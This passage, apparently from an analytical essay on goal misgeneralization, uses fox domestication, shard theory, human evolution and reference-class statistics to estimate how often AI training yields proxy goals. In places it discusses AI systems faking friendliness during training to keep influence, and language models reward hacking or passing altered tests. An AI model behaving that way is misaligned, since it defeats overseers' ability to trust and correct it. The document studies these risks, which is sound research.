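A dog breeder, for example, chooses both the trait and the surroundings in which the dog has to show it. Someone who wants a dog that is safe with children can raise puppies among children and stop breeding from any that bite. If the breeder suspects that a dog behaves well only when its owner is in the room, the owner can leave and watch through a window. The breeder can thus add separating situations, in the sense used for the maze games.

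### The Russian fox experiment

The best-documented attempt to breed for friendliness alone began in Siberia in 1959. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. In later years, his team typically let only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. To ensure that differences in tameness came from selection, they did not train the foxes and kept most of them in cages with only brief human contact.

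An experimenter tested each pup every month from the age of one month, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. In a second test the pup was loose among other pups and could approach either them or the experimenter, which helped to distinguish liking people from liking company in general. At seven or eight months the team assigned each fox to a class. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the next tolerated handling without showing pleasure, and those in the third wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add an "elite" class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The first and last figures below come from Trut, in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017), and the others from the 1999 report.

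| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| About 30 to 35 | 70–80% |
| 58 | About 70% |

To check that tameness was inherited, Trut moved embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a second line that the team had bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. About 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter was genetic. Breeders predict progress with the formula

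R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents score above their generation's average, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on in a predictable way, and R is the rise in the next generation's average. If h² is 0.35, parents who score 2 points above average have offspring who score 0.7 points above it. Ten such generations would raise the average by 7 points, provided that the variation lasted.

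The share of foxes outside the elite class, 20 to 30%, doesn't measure how often selection produced proxy goals. A fox that lets people stroke it but doesn't seem to enjoy it is less friendly than the breeders hoped, but it isn't pursuing a different goal. A fox that came to the hand only for the food would have a proxy goal, and to identify such foxes, researchers would have to watch them in situations unlike the test.

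There is a little evidence of this kind. Several foxes escaped from the farm over the years and all of them came back, but they probably could not have survived in the wild, so hunger would explain their return as well as affection would. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with an elite vixen named Pushinka. Pushinka was frantic at first and hardly ate, but after about a week she lay at Trut's feet and enjoyed walks. When her pups were born, she carried one over to Trut. One evening that July, Pushinka heard footsteps and ran at the stranger, the night guard, barking like a guard dog. She stopped once Trut spoke calmly to him.

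Trut regards the episode as proof of doglike loyalty. But the team had selected foxes for friendliness to people, and Pushinka had never before been fierce towards anyone. Once she had a home and a companion, she showed a fierceness that none of the tests would have revealed. This is one fox on one evening, and estimating a base rate for bred animals would require many observations of this kind.

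### What the critics of the experiment found

*The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes the founding animals as practically a wild population. But *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Photographs from the 1920s show unusually friendly farm foxes there. Maternally inherited DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes was all of Canadian origin. Trut herself had said that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. A later genetic study, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, infers from the speed of the early changes that the useful variation was already present at the start.

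Selection therefore spread and strengthened a trait that some of the foxes already had. According to Lord and colleagues, breeders of working dogs similarly start with dogs that already herd or that leave livestock alone, and one study of nervousness in dogs found a change within three generations. Belyaev tried to breed tame river otters from wild stock, but few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

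This criticism makes the foxes poor evidence that selection can create friendliness where there was none. But a pretrained language model has already learned from human writing what friendly behaviour looks like, so rewarding it for being friendly may be more like breeding Canadian farm foxes than breeding wild otters. The same writing also contains a lot of unfriendly behaviour, which a carelessly designed reward could strengthen just as quickly.

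Lord and colleagues mainly disputed a different claim, that breeding foxes for tameness alone also produced white patches, floppy ears and curled tails. Patches and floppy ears already occurred on the Canadian farms. White patches were more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones (12% versus 1%), but ears that stayed floppy for longer were about equally rare in both (0.23% versus 0.17%), and nobody had shown that tamer individuals were more likely to have either trait. Zeder (2020) disputes their evaluation in *Straw Foxes*. Unplanned changes in the foxes would support a common worry about AI, that selecting for one property also alters others that nobody is checking. The foxes are weaker evidence for this than people used to think. Pugs' breathing problems are a clearer example of an unwanted effect of breeding.

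Domesticated animals are also a problematic reference class. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and Karlsson, 2020) points out that they all share increased tameness because tameness is part of how we define a domesticated species. The success rate in that class is therefore 100% by definition. As with evolutionary traps, a base rate would need the full list of attempts. Even that list would not show what selectively bred otters would have wanted, because the otters failed by not breeding.

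### Limits of the breeding comparison

Nobody has tested how a bred animal would behave if it had much greater abilities or many more options. Dogs rely on people for food and shelter, and they cannot rearrange the world to suit themselves. A dog that loves its owner's company is a good companion partly because it can't stop its owner from leaving. If it had human intelligence and could keep its owner at home, the same affection might be less welcome.

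Christiano partly answers this by arguing that nothing in foreseeable AI development requires one big leap from low to high intelligence. Developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, just as his imagined breeders keep selecting. This works only while the trainers can tell friendliness from a good imitation. A fox doesn't know that its score decides whether it will breed, but Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training because doing well preserves their influence. Selection on behaviour would then favour systems that imitate friendliness as much as those that have it. His imagined breeders would have to detect the difference by some other means, and it is hard to say how long they could do so, even if they were very careful.

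Another objection is that a breeder has to wait for random variation to produce a friendlier animal, while gradient descent adjusts a network directly. This difference may favour AI. Breeders got friendly dogs anyway, and developers might do better because they can target an unwanted habit much more precisely. But small random changes to a wolf always produce something very like a wolf, and people know roughly what wolves are like. Training can change a network far more, from a starting point that people understand less well.

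Breeding also seems to leave most of an animal's other motives unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, reports that domestication usually changes how easily something triggers a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people, the birds became calmer but were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. The elite foxes lost their fear and even competed for human attention, but they kept their other motives. Tame animals are therefore an example of success if the intended goal is friendliness, but not if a developer needs a system whose other goals never override its friendliness.

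### Learning within one life

The foxes' attachment to people came partly from selection and partly from each pup's own experience. Ordinary fox pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks old, but Trut found that domesticated pups do so at nine weeks or later. Selection therefore gave the pups more time to get used to people. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that learning within a lifetime, rather than selection, is the process to compare with AI training.

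Their account is called *shard theory*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour plans that involve the friend. The tendency becomes active in situations like those that produced the reward. Turner and Pope call it a *shard* and think a person's values consist of many shards.

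In this comparison, inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of a smile or a sweet taste, correspond to the training reward, and the adult's values correspond to the trained system's goals. The brain also learns from prediction errors, which resembles a language model's pretraining. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, contrasts an AI that ruthlessly maximises one thing with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". The maze mouse that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others fits the "mishmash" description.

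The hopeful part of the argument is that this process reliably leads people to care about certain things, and nearly everyone comes to care about some friends or relatives. The genome cannot contain the idea of a particular friend, and the inborn reward responds only to something like a smile. Yet people want their friends to be well even when they can't see them, and few would accept a pill that made them *believe* a friend was happy while the friend suffered. So a crude reward can lead to concern for how a friend is actually doing, and it does so in billions of people who grow up in very different places.

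These billions of people are more useful here than they were for the evolution argument. Each child is a separate run of the learning process, so the regularity is evidence that the result doesn't depend on luck. But all the runs use nearly the same kind of brain and the same inborn rewards. They are like one network design trained with many random seeds, and a different design might turn out differently. Natural selection also had a very long time to remove brains and rewards that produced people who couldn't live with others. The regularity may come as much from that selection as from reward learning in general. Turner and Pope can answer that, whatever its origin, some mechanism in the brain must turn simple rewards into concern for others, and that developers could study and copy it.

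People also can't choose their inborn rewards, and some of these strengthen bad behaviour. For example, humiliating a rival or getting away with a lie can feel good. Parents and teachers have to work against such rewards, and they don't always succeed. Developers, like breeders, can choose what to reward, so they might get better results than parents do. That advantage depends on how good their choices are, and somebody chose the coding graders that gave full marks for altered tests.

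Some people accept the comparison with lifetime learning and still find it worrying. They imagine an engineer who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago and gave it sensible rewards for eating sweet food and exploring. This engineer could have predicted that people would love their children, but probably not that they would explore imaginary countries on a screen or take drugs to suppress their appetite. On this view, a designer can predict a mind's broad concerns but not the details. Whether that is good enough for AI depends on how much harm the details could do.

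### Why the same biology gives different estimates

Much of the disagreement comes from judging the same facts by different standards. Consider a neutered spaniel that is gentle and fetches things. By the breeder's standard it is a success. By the standard of the evolution argument it is a failure, because it will never have puppies and doesn't care.

The evolution argument is about whether a creature wants what selection scored, while the breeding comparison is about whether it does what somebody hoped for. An elite fox wants human company and has no interest in its test score, but the breeders never wanted it to care about the score. Similarly, a person who loves a friend is not trying to maximise activity in the brain's reward system. Foxes, spaniels and friendships can therefore support a high estimate of how often AIs fail to pursue their *training reward*, as contraception does, but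 the same animals support a much lower estimate of how often AIs fail to pursue the *intended goal*. Estimating the second rate from lifetime learning requires imagining a designer, since nobody chose the rewards, and the result depends on what that designer is assumed to have wanted.

The comparisons also differ in how severely the result has been tested. Before contraception existed, human desires would have looked like a fairly good match for fitness. Dogs have never had a comparable opportunity to satisfy their liking for people in a way that people would hate. Counting dogs as successes is like counting AI systems as successes when they have never faced a situation where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Part of the lower failure rate is therefore due to the absence of tests that nobody has been able to run.

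## Which features should decide whether a case is relevant

Every case so far resembles a new AI system in some ways and differs from it in others, so people can always find a reason to accept or reject a comparison. Those reasons settle nothing unless people agree on which features count. People in other fields have worked out tests for the same problem.

### Tests from other fields

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, proposed a test based on frequencies. A feature C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if the members of A that have C show a different frequency of B from A as a whole:

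P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

To estimate whether John Smith will be alive in ten years, we should consider his age, occupation and health. We should ignore his eye colour and the number on his licence plate, because we don't expect survival rates to differ by either. Dividing a class by an irrelevant feature also wastes evidence, since it leaves fewer cases to count. Salmon therefore replaced Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. He recommended the *broadest homogeneous* class, meaning the broadest one that no relevant feature divides further.

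A critique also titled *Statistical Explanation*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that scientific explanations cannot in general meet this condition. Salmon accepted that in practice people often have to use a class that they don't know how to divide, even though it may be divisible.

Testing one feature at a time can also mislead when two features interact. Suppose that when the reward is right, 80% of systems learn the proxy if separating situations were rare in training and 20% if they were common, and that these percentages are reversed when the reward is wrong. In an equal mix of both kinds of system, 50% learn the proxy whether separating situations were rare or common. Someone who looked only at the mix would conclude that the frequency of separating situations is irrelevant, though it changes the rate by 60 percentage points within each kind.

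Bruno de Finetti's test uses expectations instead of known frequencies. Cases are *exchangeable* if swapping their labels would not change what we expect of them. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the example of people's responses to a drug. If the people differ in sex and ethnic group and received different doses, we would hesitate to treat all the responses as exchangeable, but we often could within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, extend this to a new case that is exchangeable with a large number of old ones. The probability that the new case will have a given outcome is the frequency of that outcome among the old cases.

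Suppose you have ten files that describe how ten AI systems were trained, with the results removed. Nine are past cases and one is the new system. The cases are exchangeable for you if you would give the same odds on a proxy goal for every file, without first wanting to know which one describes the new system.

Exchangeability is a demanding standard. De Finetti proved that someone who treats an unlimited sequence of cases as exchangeable must reason as if one fixed but unknown chance had produced them all. Training methods change, and developers learn from earlier failures, so a case from 2018 and one from 2026 may not deserve equal weight. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs about a sequence should be fully exchangeable.

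But exchangeable cases can differ. In 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. As *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) explains, statisticians now routinely use partial pooling, in which the variation between schools determines how far each school's estimate moves towards the average.

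Lindley and Novick also show that frequencies alone can't determine which features to use, because we need to know what causes what to decide whether to divide the cases by a feature. In their example, 50% of 40 treated patients recover, against 40% of 40 untreated patients. Yet the untreated do better by 10 percentage points among both men and women. The treatment looks good overall only because the doctor gave it mostly to men, who recover more often anyway, so a new patient should refuse it. The same numbers could also describe plants, with white and black varieties in place of treated and untreated patients, high yield in place of recovery, and tall and short plants in place of men and women. Here a farmer should choose the white variety, presumably because growing tall is one of the ways it produces a higher yield.

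Records of AI systems could easily mislead in the same way. If developers mostly retrain the systems they catch following a proxy, retrained systems may have a worse record than the rest even if retraining improved each one.

Medical researchers face the problem whenever they compare patients on a new treatment with past patients instead of a randomly chosen control group. In 1976, Pocock listed six conditions for doing this, which Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, set out in full:

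- The past patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the new control group receives.
- They took part in a recent study with the same rules on who could join.
- Both studies evaluated the treatment by the same methods.
- Important patient characteristics were distributed similarly in both groups.
- The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators.
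- Nothing else suggests that the two groups would have different results.

For a new language-model agent, perhaps only the same developer's previous model comes close to meeting these conditions. Hatswell and colleagues think researchers can relax some of the conditions if they adjust for the differences statistically. But no adjustment will help when two groups barely overlap, as with foxes and language models.

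The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts imperfect comparisons. Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, found 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, in selected areas of medicine, that relied on comparison groups from outside the trial. The FDA is more willing to accept such groups when a disease has high and predictable mortality. If nearly every untreated infant with a disease dies, a roughly matched group of past patients is enough to show that a drug works. Nobody can predict the frequency of proxy goals nearly as confidently, so a poorly matched reference class is a more serious problem.

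An argument from a single example does not always get stronger as the two cases become more similar, though textbooks often say it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that there might be life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, because it is colder. But cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity doesn't make life on Mars today more likely.

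Paul Bartha's alternative requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the conclusion. It also requires that the new case have no known difference that would break that connection. In CoinRun, the connection is that "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so training could not favour the coin. This connection isn't affected by the new system writing software instead of playing a cartoon game, but training that often separated the two goals would weaken it greatly.

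Salmon's test requires many cases with known outcomes, and there are few independent ones. We can apply Bartha's test to a single case if we understand how its outcome came about. To decide which features are relevant to proxy goals, we therefore have to rely heavily on experiments that explain individual cases.

### The cases side by side

The disputes over the individual cases suggest seven features that might matter. Several entries in the table, especially in the last column, are judgements because developers publish little about how they train their agents.

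| Feature | Game-playing agents | Classifiers | Language models tested for hacking | Humans and natural selection | Breeding and lifetime learning | New language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating situations in training | Set by researchers, often none | Few | Unknown to outsiders | Few before contraception | Breeders can add them | Unknown to outsiders |
| Reward right in those situations | Yes | Mostly | Not always | Nobody intended a goal | Mostly in breeding, less so in childhood | Probably not always |
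| What the process trained | The acting network | The labelling network | The acting network | The genome | The genome in breeding, the brain in childhood | The acting network |
| Could represent the intended goal | Usually | Often | Usually | Not fitness, until recently | Unclear for foxes | Usually |
| Designers could inspect and retrain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No designers | Breeders see only behaviour | Yes |
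| Size of the shift after training | Often one moved object | New hospitals, altered pictures or sentences | Impossible tasks | Very large | Small for dogs | Unknown, possibly large |
| Acts over time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The new agent is most like the language models that researchers have already tested. That class is only useful if it also contains the models that did not exploit their graders. Salmon adopted the mathematician Richard von Mises's rule that we must be able to decide whether a case belongs to a class without knowing its outcome. "Language models trained with automatic graders" satisfies this rule, but "language models that exploit their graders" does not.

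A row matters only if changing that feature changes the outcome, so counting matching rows would be a mistake, just like counting similarities between Mars and Antarctica. The evidence that a feature affects the outcome is much stronger for some rows than for others.

### Features that experiments have tested

The best-supported feature is the share of training situations that separate the proxy goal from the intended one, because raising that share far enough largely corrected the maze agents and most of the word-overlap classifiers.

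Whether the reward was right in those situations has weaker support. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it was, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share α of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and that in a fraction w of those mazes the reward is mistakenly for reaching the corner. The mouse earns 1 for reaching the rewarded place and 0 otherwise. In the separating mazes, a mouse that always goes to the cheese is right 1 − w of the time, and one that always goes to the corner is right w of the time. The first mouse's average advantage over all the mazes is therefore

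α(1 − w) − αw = α(1 − 2w).

With α = 10% and no mistakes in the reward, the advantage is 0.10. If 40% of the rewards in separating mazes are wrong, the advantage falls to 0.02, the same as with a perfect reward and α = 2%. If 60% are wrong, it is −0.02, and adding more separating mazes lowers it further. A mouse that could tell where the reward was mistaken would do better than either, since it would earn 1 every time. A language model that has learned to predict its grader is like this mouse.

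Experiments on language models support part of this. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack followed its grader's preferences much more than the ordinary version did, so rewarding the wrong behaviour can change what a model pursues. The prediction that *more* separating situations would then strengthen the proxy still rests only on argument. Varying α and w together in the mazes would be an easy way to test it.

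There is also some evidence that retraining by designers matters. Regret-based training, which automates it, worked well in small mazes by increasing the share of separating levels. So a forecaster who already knows the final mix of training levels shouldn't lower the estimate again because a search produced that mix. There is less evidence that inspection matters. Mini and colleagues' work on the maze mouse shows that inspection can reveal something useful in a small network, but it doesn't show that developers who inspect their systems end up with fewer proxy goals.

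The size of the distribution shift changes behaviour. The maze mouse reached the cheese more often when it was close by. An agent with a proxy goal also does more damage when it often meets situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. But a shift that comes after training can't change what the system has already learned. The size of the shift therefore helps to estimate how often a proxy goal will cause trouble, or how soon somebody will notice it, but not how often training produces one.

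The evidence is mixed on whether a system that can represent the intended goal is more likely to learn it. A network that had already learned about dogs and cats mostly ignored a shortcut that misled the same network trained from scratch, but pretraining changes many things besides the concepts a network has. BERT, however, relied on word overlap even though it probably had the grammatical information it needed. Having the right concept may make the intended goal easier to learn, but it isn't enough to ensure that a system learns it.

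### Features supported mainly by argument

Critics of the evolution comparison argue that selection shaped only a genome, and each brain then learned for itself from that starting point. This argument is strong by Bartha's standard because the difference affects the process that is supposed to have produced the mismatch. But it doesn't establish how much the frequency of proxy goals would change. Researchers could measure that by training two groups of agents for the same task, adjusting one group directly and selecting only the starting point and built-in rewards of the other. Singh and colleagues' simulations used only the second method.

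Language-model agents also make the distinction less clear than the table suggests. Developers train the network that acts, but it can pick up new habits from the text it is given, as one of Shah and colleagues' models did from ten examples. If an agent works for weeks and keeps notes, its trained network is partly a starting point for what it learns while working. The human comparison might then be somewhat more relevant, though mainly to what happens after training.

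Classifiers are usually excluded because they don't act over time, which is mostly a matter of definition. Comparing them with game-playing agents can't show how much this feature matters, because the two also differ in training and data. The higher hacking rates of language models with tools can't show it either, since the models' earlier training with tools may explain them. A better experiment would give one network the same pictures, with the same misleading feature, first to label and then to seek out in a maze.

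Arguments can still justify excluding a case, since we don't need an experiment before ignoring the foxes' fur. They are less useful for deciding how much weight a case should get. Someone convinced that the genome matters knows to give the human case less weight than a trained agent, but not whether to give it half as much or a hundredth as much.

### Which proxies, and how often

Relevance also depends on the question. Salmon defines relevance with respect to a particular outcome, and Lindley and Novick point out that the same units can be exchangeable in one quantity but not in another. For proxy goals, the question of which proxies a system is likely to learn is especially easy to confuse with the question of how often systems learn any.

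The pneumonia classifiers are a good guide to which proxies a network may learn, but not to how often networks learn them. A developer whose agent reads X-rays should expect the network to detect hospital markings, and should test for that. Similarly, the hacking tests are more useful for showing developers which tricks to look for than for estimating a rate, because experiments designed to produce a failure can be excellent evidence of its causes but are poor evidence of its frequency.

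Suppose a developer had trained twelve similar agents and found that three of them followed proxy goals, each a different one. That record would help estimate how likely a thirteenth agent is to have a proxy goal, but it would be nearly useless for predicting which one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes analogies that show an idea is worth taking seriously from analogies that give it a probability, and warns that translating between the two is difficult. Hubinger and colleagues mostly used human evolution in the first way, while Yudkowsky and Soares used it to support a claim about probability. The human case can be good enough to show that an idea deserves attention and still be far too weak to establish how probable it is.

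### Choosing the features in advance

People usually argue about relevance after they know how the cases turned out, so they can choose features that give the answer they want, perhaps without noticing. A small calculation shows how easy this is. Suppose there are 20 past cases, 10 of which ended with a proxy goal, and seven features that have no connection with the outcome. Each feature divides the cases at random into two groups of 10, and the new system belongs to one of them. For any one feature, the chance that the new system's group contains at least seven failures is about 9%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the seven is

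1 − (1 − 0.089)⁷ ≈ 48%.

Someone who wants a high estimate therefore has about an even chance of finding a feature that raises it from 50% to 70% or more, and someone who wants a low estimate has the same chance of finding one that lowers it to 30% or less. If they can also combine features, they have 127 possible classes to choose from.

In medicine, *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* warns that choosing a comparison group after the fact can produce selection bias. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, a study of childhood cancer trials, reports evidence that studies with historical controls are biased in favour of the new treatment. Hatswell and colleagues describe a less obvious bias in studies that accept only patients who have first completed a period without their old treatment, since anyone who died in that period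 is missing from the results. Released AI models may have a similar problem, because the public record omits models that developers abandoned after finding something wrong.

One remedy is to fix the rules before looking at the data. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* recommends that researchers list the variables they need and define whom to include and exclude before they search any patient registry. A forecaster could likewise write down the relevant features, what counts as a proxy outcome and what counts as one case. Someone else could then sort the cases using descriptions of the training that leave out the results. If the rules include selective breeding, the foxes stay in whether or not they turned out friendly.

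This is harder for the famous cases, since nearly everyone who would write the rules already knows that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Systems that nobody has evaluated yet would be a fairer test of the rules. A forecaster could publish the rules now, apply them to the next twenty models released, and see whether models that the rules group together have similar rates of proxy goals.

A list of features fixed in advance can still be incomplete. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* repeats the statistician Schneiderman's point that using past patients for comparison almost assumes you already know everything that determines how patients respond, and adds that researchers keep discovering new factors. They will probably keep discovering new factors in AI training too. When an experiment shows that a feature missing from the list matters, the forecaster should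 add it, and can publish the estimates with and without it so that readers can see how much they were changed by a decision made after some of the results were known.

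## How the choice of class changes the estimate

Suppose a developer has trained a new language-model agent and wants a prior for whether it has a proxy goal. The developer has a list of 25 past cases in four classes. Five are real. Four of these are the published demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues (CoinRun, two mazes, and Keys and Chests), in all of which the agent followed a proxy. The fifth is human evolution, counted as a single failure. The other 20 are invented, because nobody has a suitable list of classifiers or language models. In these invented cases, six of ten separately trained classifiers relied on a shortcut, and two of ten separately trained language models exploited their tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example counts all of these failures as proxy outcomes, despite the objections to treating them alike.

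### Five estimates from one list

If k of the n cases in a class had a proxy outcome, a reasonable estimate for the next case is

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

This is the share of failures after adding one imaginary case that counts as half a failure and half a success. Without it, the estimate would be 100% for both game agents and evolution, but four cases, let alone one, are too few to justify certainty. The imaginary case matters less as real cases accumulate.

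| Reference class | Counts | Proxy outcomes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents | Real | 4 of 4 | 4.5/5 = 0.90 |
| Classifiers | Invented | 6 of 10 | 6.5/11 = 0.59 |
| Language models | Invented | 2 of 10 | 2.5/11 = 0.23 |
| Human evolution | Real | 1 of 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
| All four together | Mixed | 13 of 25 | 13.5/26 = 0.52 |

The developer's prior could be anything from 0.23 to 0.90, depending on the class.

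Adding half a failure and half a success is a convention that corresponds to a starting belief called the Jeffreys prior, which gives some extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. Laplace's older *rule of succession* adds one whole failure and one whole success, which corresponds to starting with every rate equally likely. It gives 0.67 for evolution and 0.83 for game agents, but still 0.52 for all 25 cases, so the choice of convention matters mainly for the smallest classes.

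A single number also doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) gives the example of a doctor who tells an expectant mother that a third of twins are identical. We would trust that figure less if the doctor had seen only three pairs of twins, one of them identical. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% range for evolution runs from about 0.15 to almost 1, and for the language models from about 0.04 to 0.50. Evolution is a single case, and it is also the one whose outcome people dispute. If humans count as a success, the estimate for evolution falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while the estimate for all 25 cases falls only from 0.52 to 0.48.

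### Changing what counts as one case

Suppose each of the ten language models made 100 attempts at a coding task. Two of them hacked the tests in 10 attempts each, and the other eight never did. That is 2 models out of 10, or 20 attempts out of 1,000. If the developer counts attempts for language models and leaves the other classes as they are, the full list has 31 proxy outcomes in 1,015 cases, and the estimate is

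31.5 / 1,016 = 0.03.

The estimate was 0.52 before and now rounds to 0.03, although no model has behaved differently. Language-model attempts now make up over 98% of the cases, so the other classes have little effect on the estimate. It would still round to 0.03 even if all ten classifiers had relied on a shortcut.

Someone who wanted a high estimate could count each of eight billion people as a separate failure of evolution, which would raise the estimate for the whole list to almost exactly 1. The choice of what counts as one case can therefore change the estimate more than the choice among the four classes. It also determines how much weight each class gets in a combined list, which is easy to overlook when the classes come from fields that count cases differently.

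### Dividing the game agents by α

Laplace used his rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, then warned that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. The same applies to the game agents, because experiments have partly explained their failures.

All four demonstrations had α = 0, meaning that training included no separating situations. With standard training at α = 10%, roughly none of the three maze games built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues produced the failure. Zero failures in three cases gives an estimate of 0.5/4, or 0.13. The count is approximate because in two of the games the failures stopped only at about that level, and counting one of them as a failure would raise the estimate to 0.38. Differences between the games do not explain the drop from 0.90, because the same three games all produced the failure at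 α = 0, which gives 3.5/4, or 0.88.

The drop from 0.90 to 0.13 is larger than the widest gap between any two of the four classes, which is 0.67, between game agents and language models. The language-model count is invented, so this comparison is only illustrative, but the drop comes from real experiments. It means that game-playing agents as a whole are a poor reference class for an individual game-playing agent. Merging the four demonstrations with the three games at α = 10% gives 4 failures in 7 and an estimate of 0.56, which is badly wrong for both groups.

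The developer of the language-model agent can't simply use 0.13 as the estimate after adding training situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal, because that figure comes from mazes where the reward was correct.

### Narrow classes with few cases, broad classes with unlike ones

Dividing classes by every feature that might matter soon leaves too few cases to estimate a rate. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes the same difficulty in court. A woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to prove that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers might compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her.

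Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a curve to fit to data. If we predict students' grades from the hours they study, a curve that is too simple misses the real relationship, while one that is too complicated fits accidents in the data and predicts badly for new students. Similarly, a broad class leaves out information and a narrow one picks up noise. Statisticians have scores for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng proposes using them to compare reference classes. He accepts that nobody knows how to find the single best class, but a court only has to decide which side's proposal is better.

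One common score, Akaike's information criterion, shows how this would work for the 25 cases:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L.

Here p is the number of rates estimated separately, and L is the probability of the recorded outcomes if each group's true rate equals its observed share. Lower scores are better. Treating all the cases as one class scores 36.6, and keeping the four classes separate scores 31.5. The best score, 29.5, comes from merging game agents with evolution and keeping the other two classes separate. But merging them improves the score only because every case in both was a failure, which is no reason to think that game agents and natural selection work alike.

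The score is less helpful for choosing the estimate the developer needs. Pairing language models with classifiers, and game agents with evolution, scores 30.9. The estimate for language models is then 8.5/21, or 0.40, compared with 0.23 when they have a class to themselves. Statisticians usually regard a difference of less than 2 between scores as weak evidence, so the 25 cases don't settle whether the estimate should be 0.23 or 0.40. The criterion also relies on approximations that are poor for classes of one or four cases. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010), a reply to Cheng, proposes choosing the relevant features instead. Dividing by α is an example, but it depended on experiments of a kind that nobody has done for most of the other features.

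A large number of cases would not remove the problem. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, analysed brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without, at 15,443 locations. A standard test of all the locations together found 198 where the groups seemed to differ, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he tested the two halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back. The dividing line was fairly arbitrary, and most of the 198 came from one region where the readings were shifted upwards as a whole. A separate analysis of that region that allowed for the shift found nothing significant.

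Efron describes the choice as a trade-off between variance, the error from having few cases, and bias, the error from including cases that are systematically different. The estimate from the game agents at α = 10% has high variance, since reclassifying one game moves it from 0.13 to 0.38. The estimate from the full list of 25 has less variance but may be far from the true rate for language models.

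### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between using only the language models and using all 25 cases. The estimate is a weighted average of the two shares:

w(2/10) + (1 − w)(13/25), with w = 10/(10 + m).

The 10 in the formula for w is the number of language models. m represents how alike the classes are, and it works like adding m imaginary language models, 52% of them failures, to the ten on the list. It should be large if the classes are nearly identical, because the other cases are then almost as informative as more language models would be, and close to zero if the classes have little in common.

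In the standard version of this model, a class's true rate typically differs from the overall average by √(0.52 × 0.48/(m + 1)). The table gives this distance and the resulting estimate for every class, with each estimate calculated using that class's own share and number of cases.

| m | Typical distance from average | Game agents | Classifiers | Language models | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
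| 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The estimate for evolution moves quickly towards the average because that class has only one case. The estimate for classifiers hardly moves because their share was already close to the average of 0.52. For language models, the prior is roughly one in four or roughly one in two, depending on m.

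Which average to use is debatable. The 13/25 includes the language models. Excluding them gives 11/15, which raises the estimate for language models at m = 10 from 0.36 to 0.47. Weighting each class equally gives an average of 0.70 and an estimate of 0.45.

### Efron and Morris on unrelated quantities

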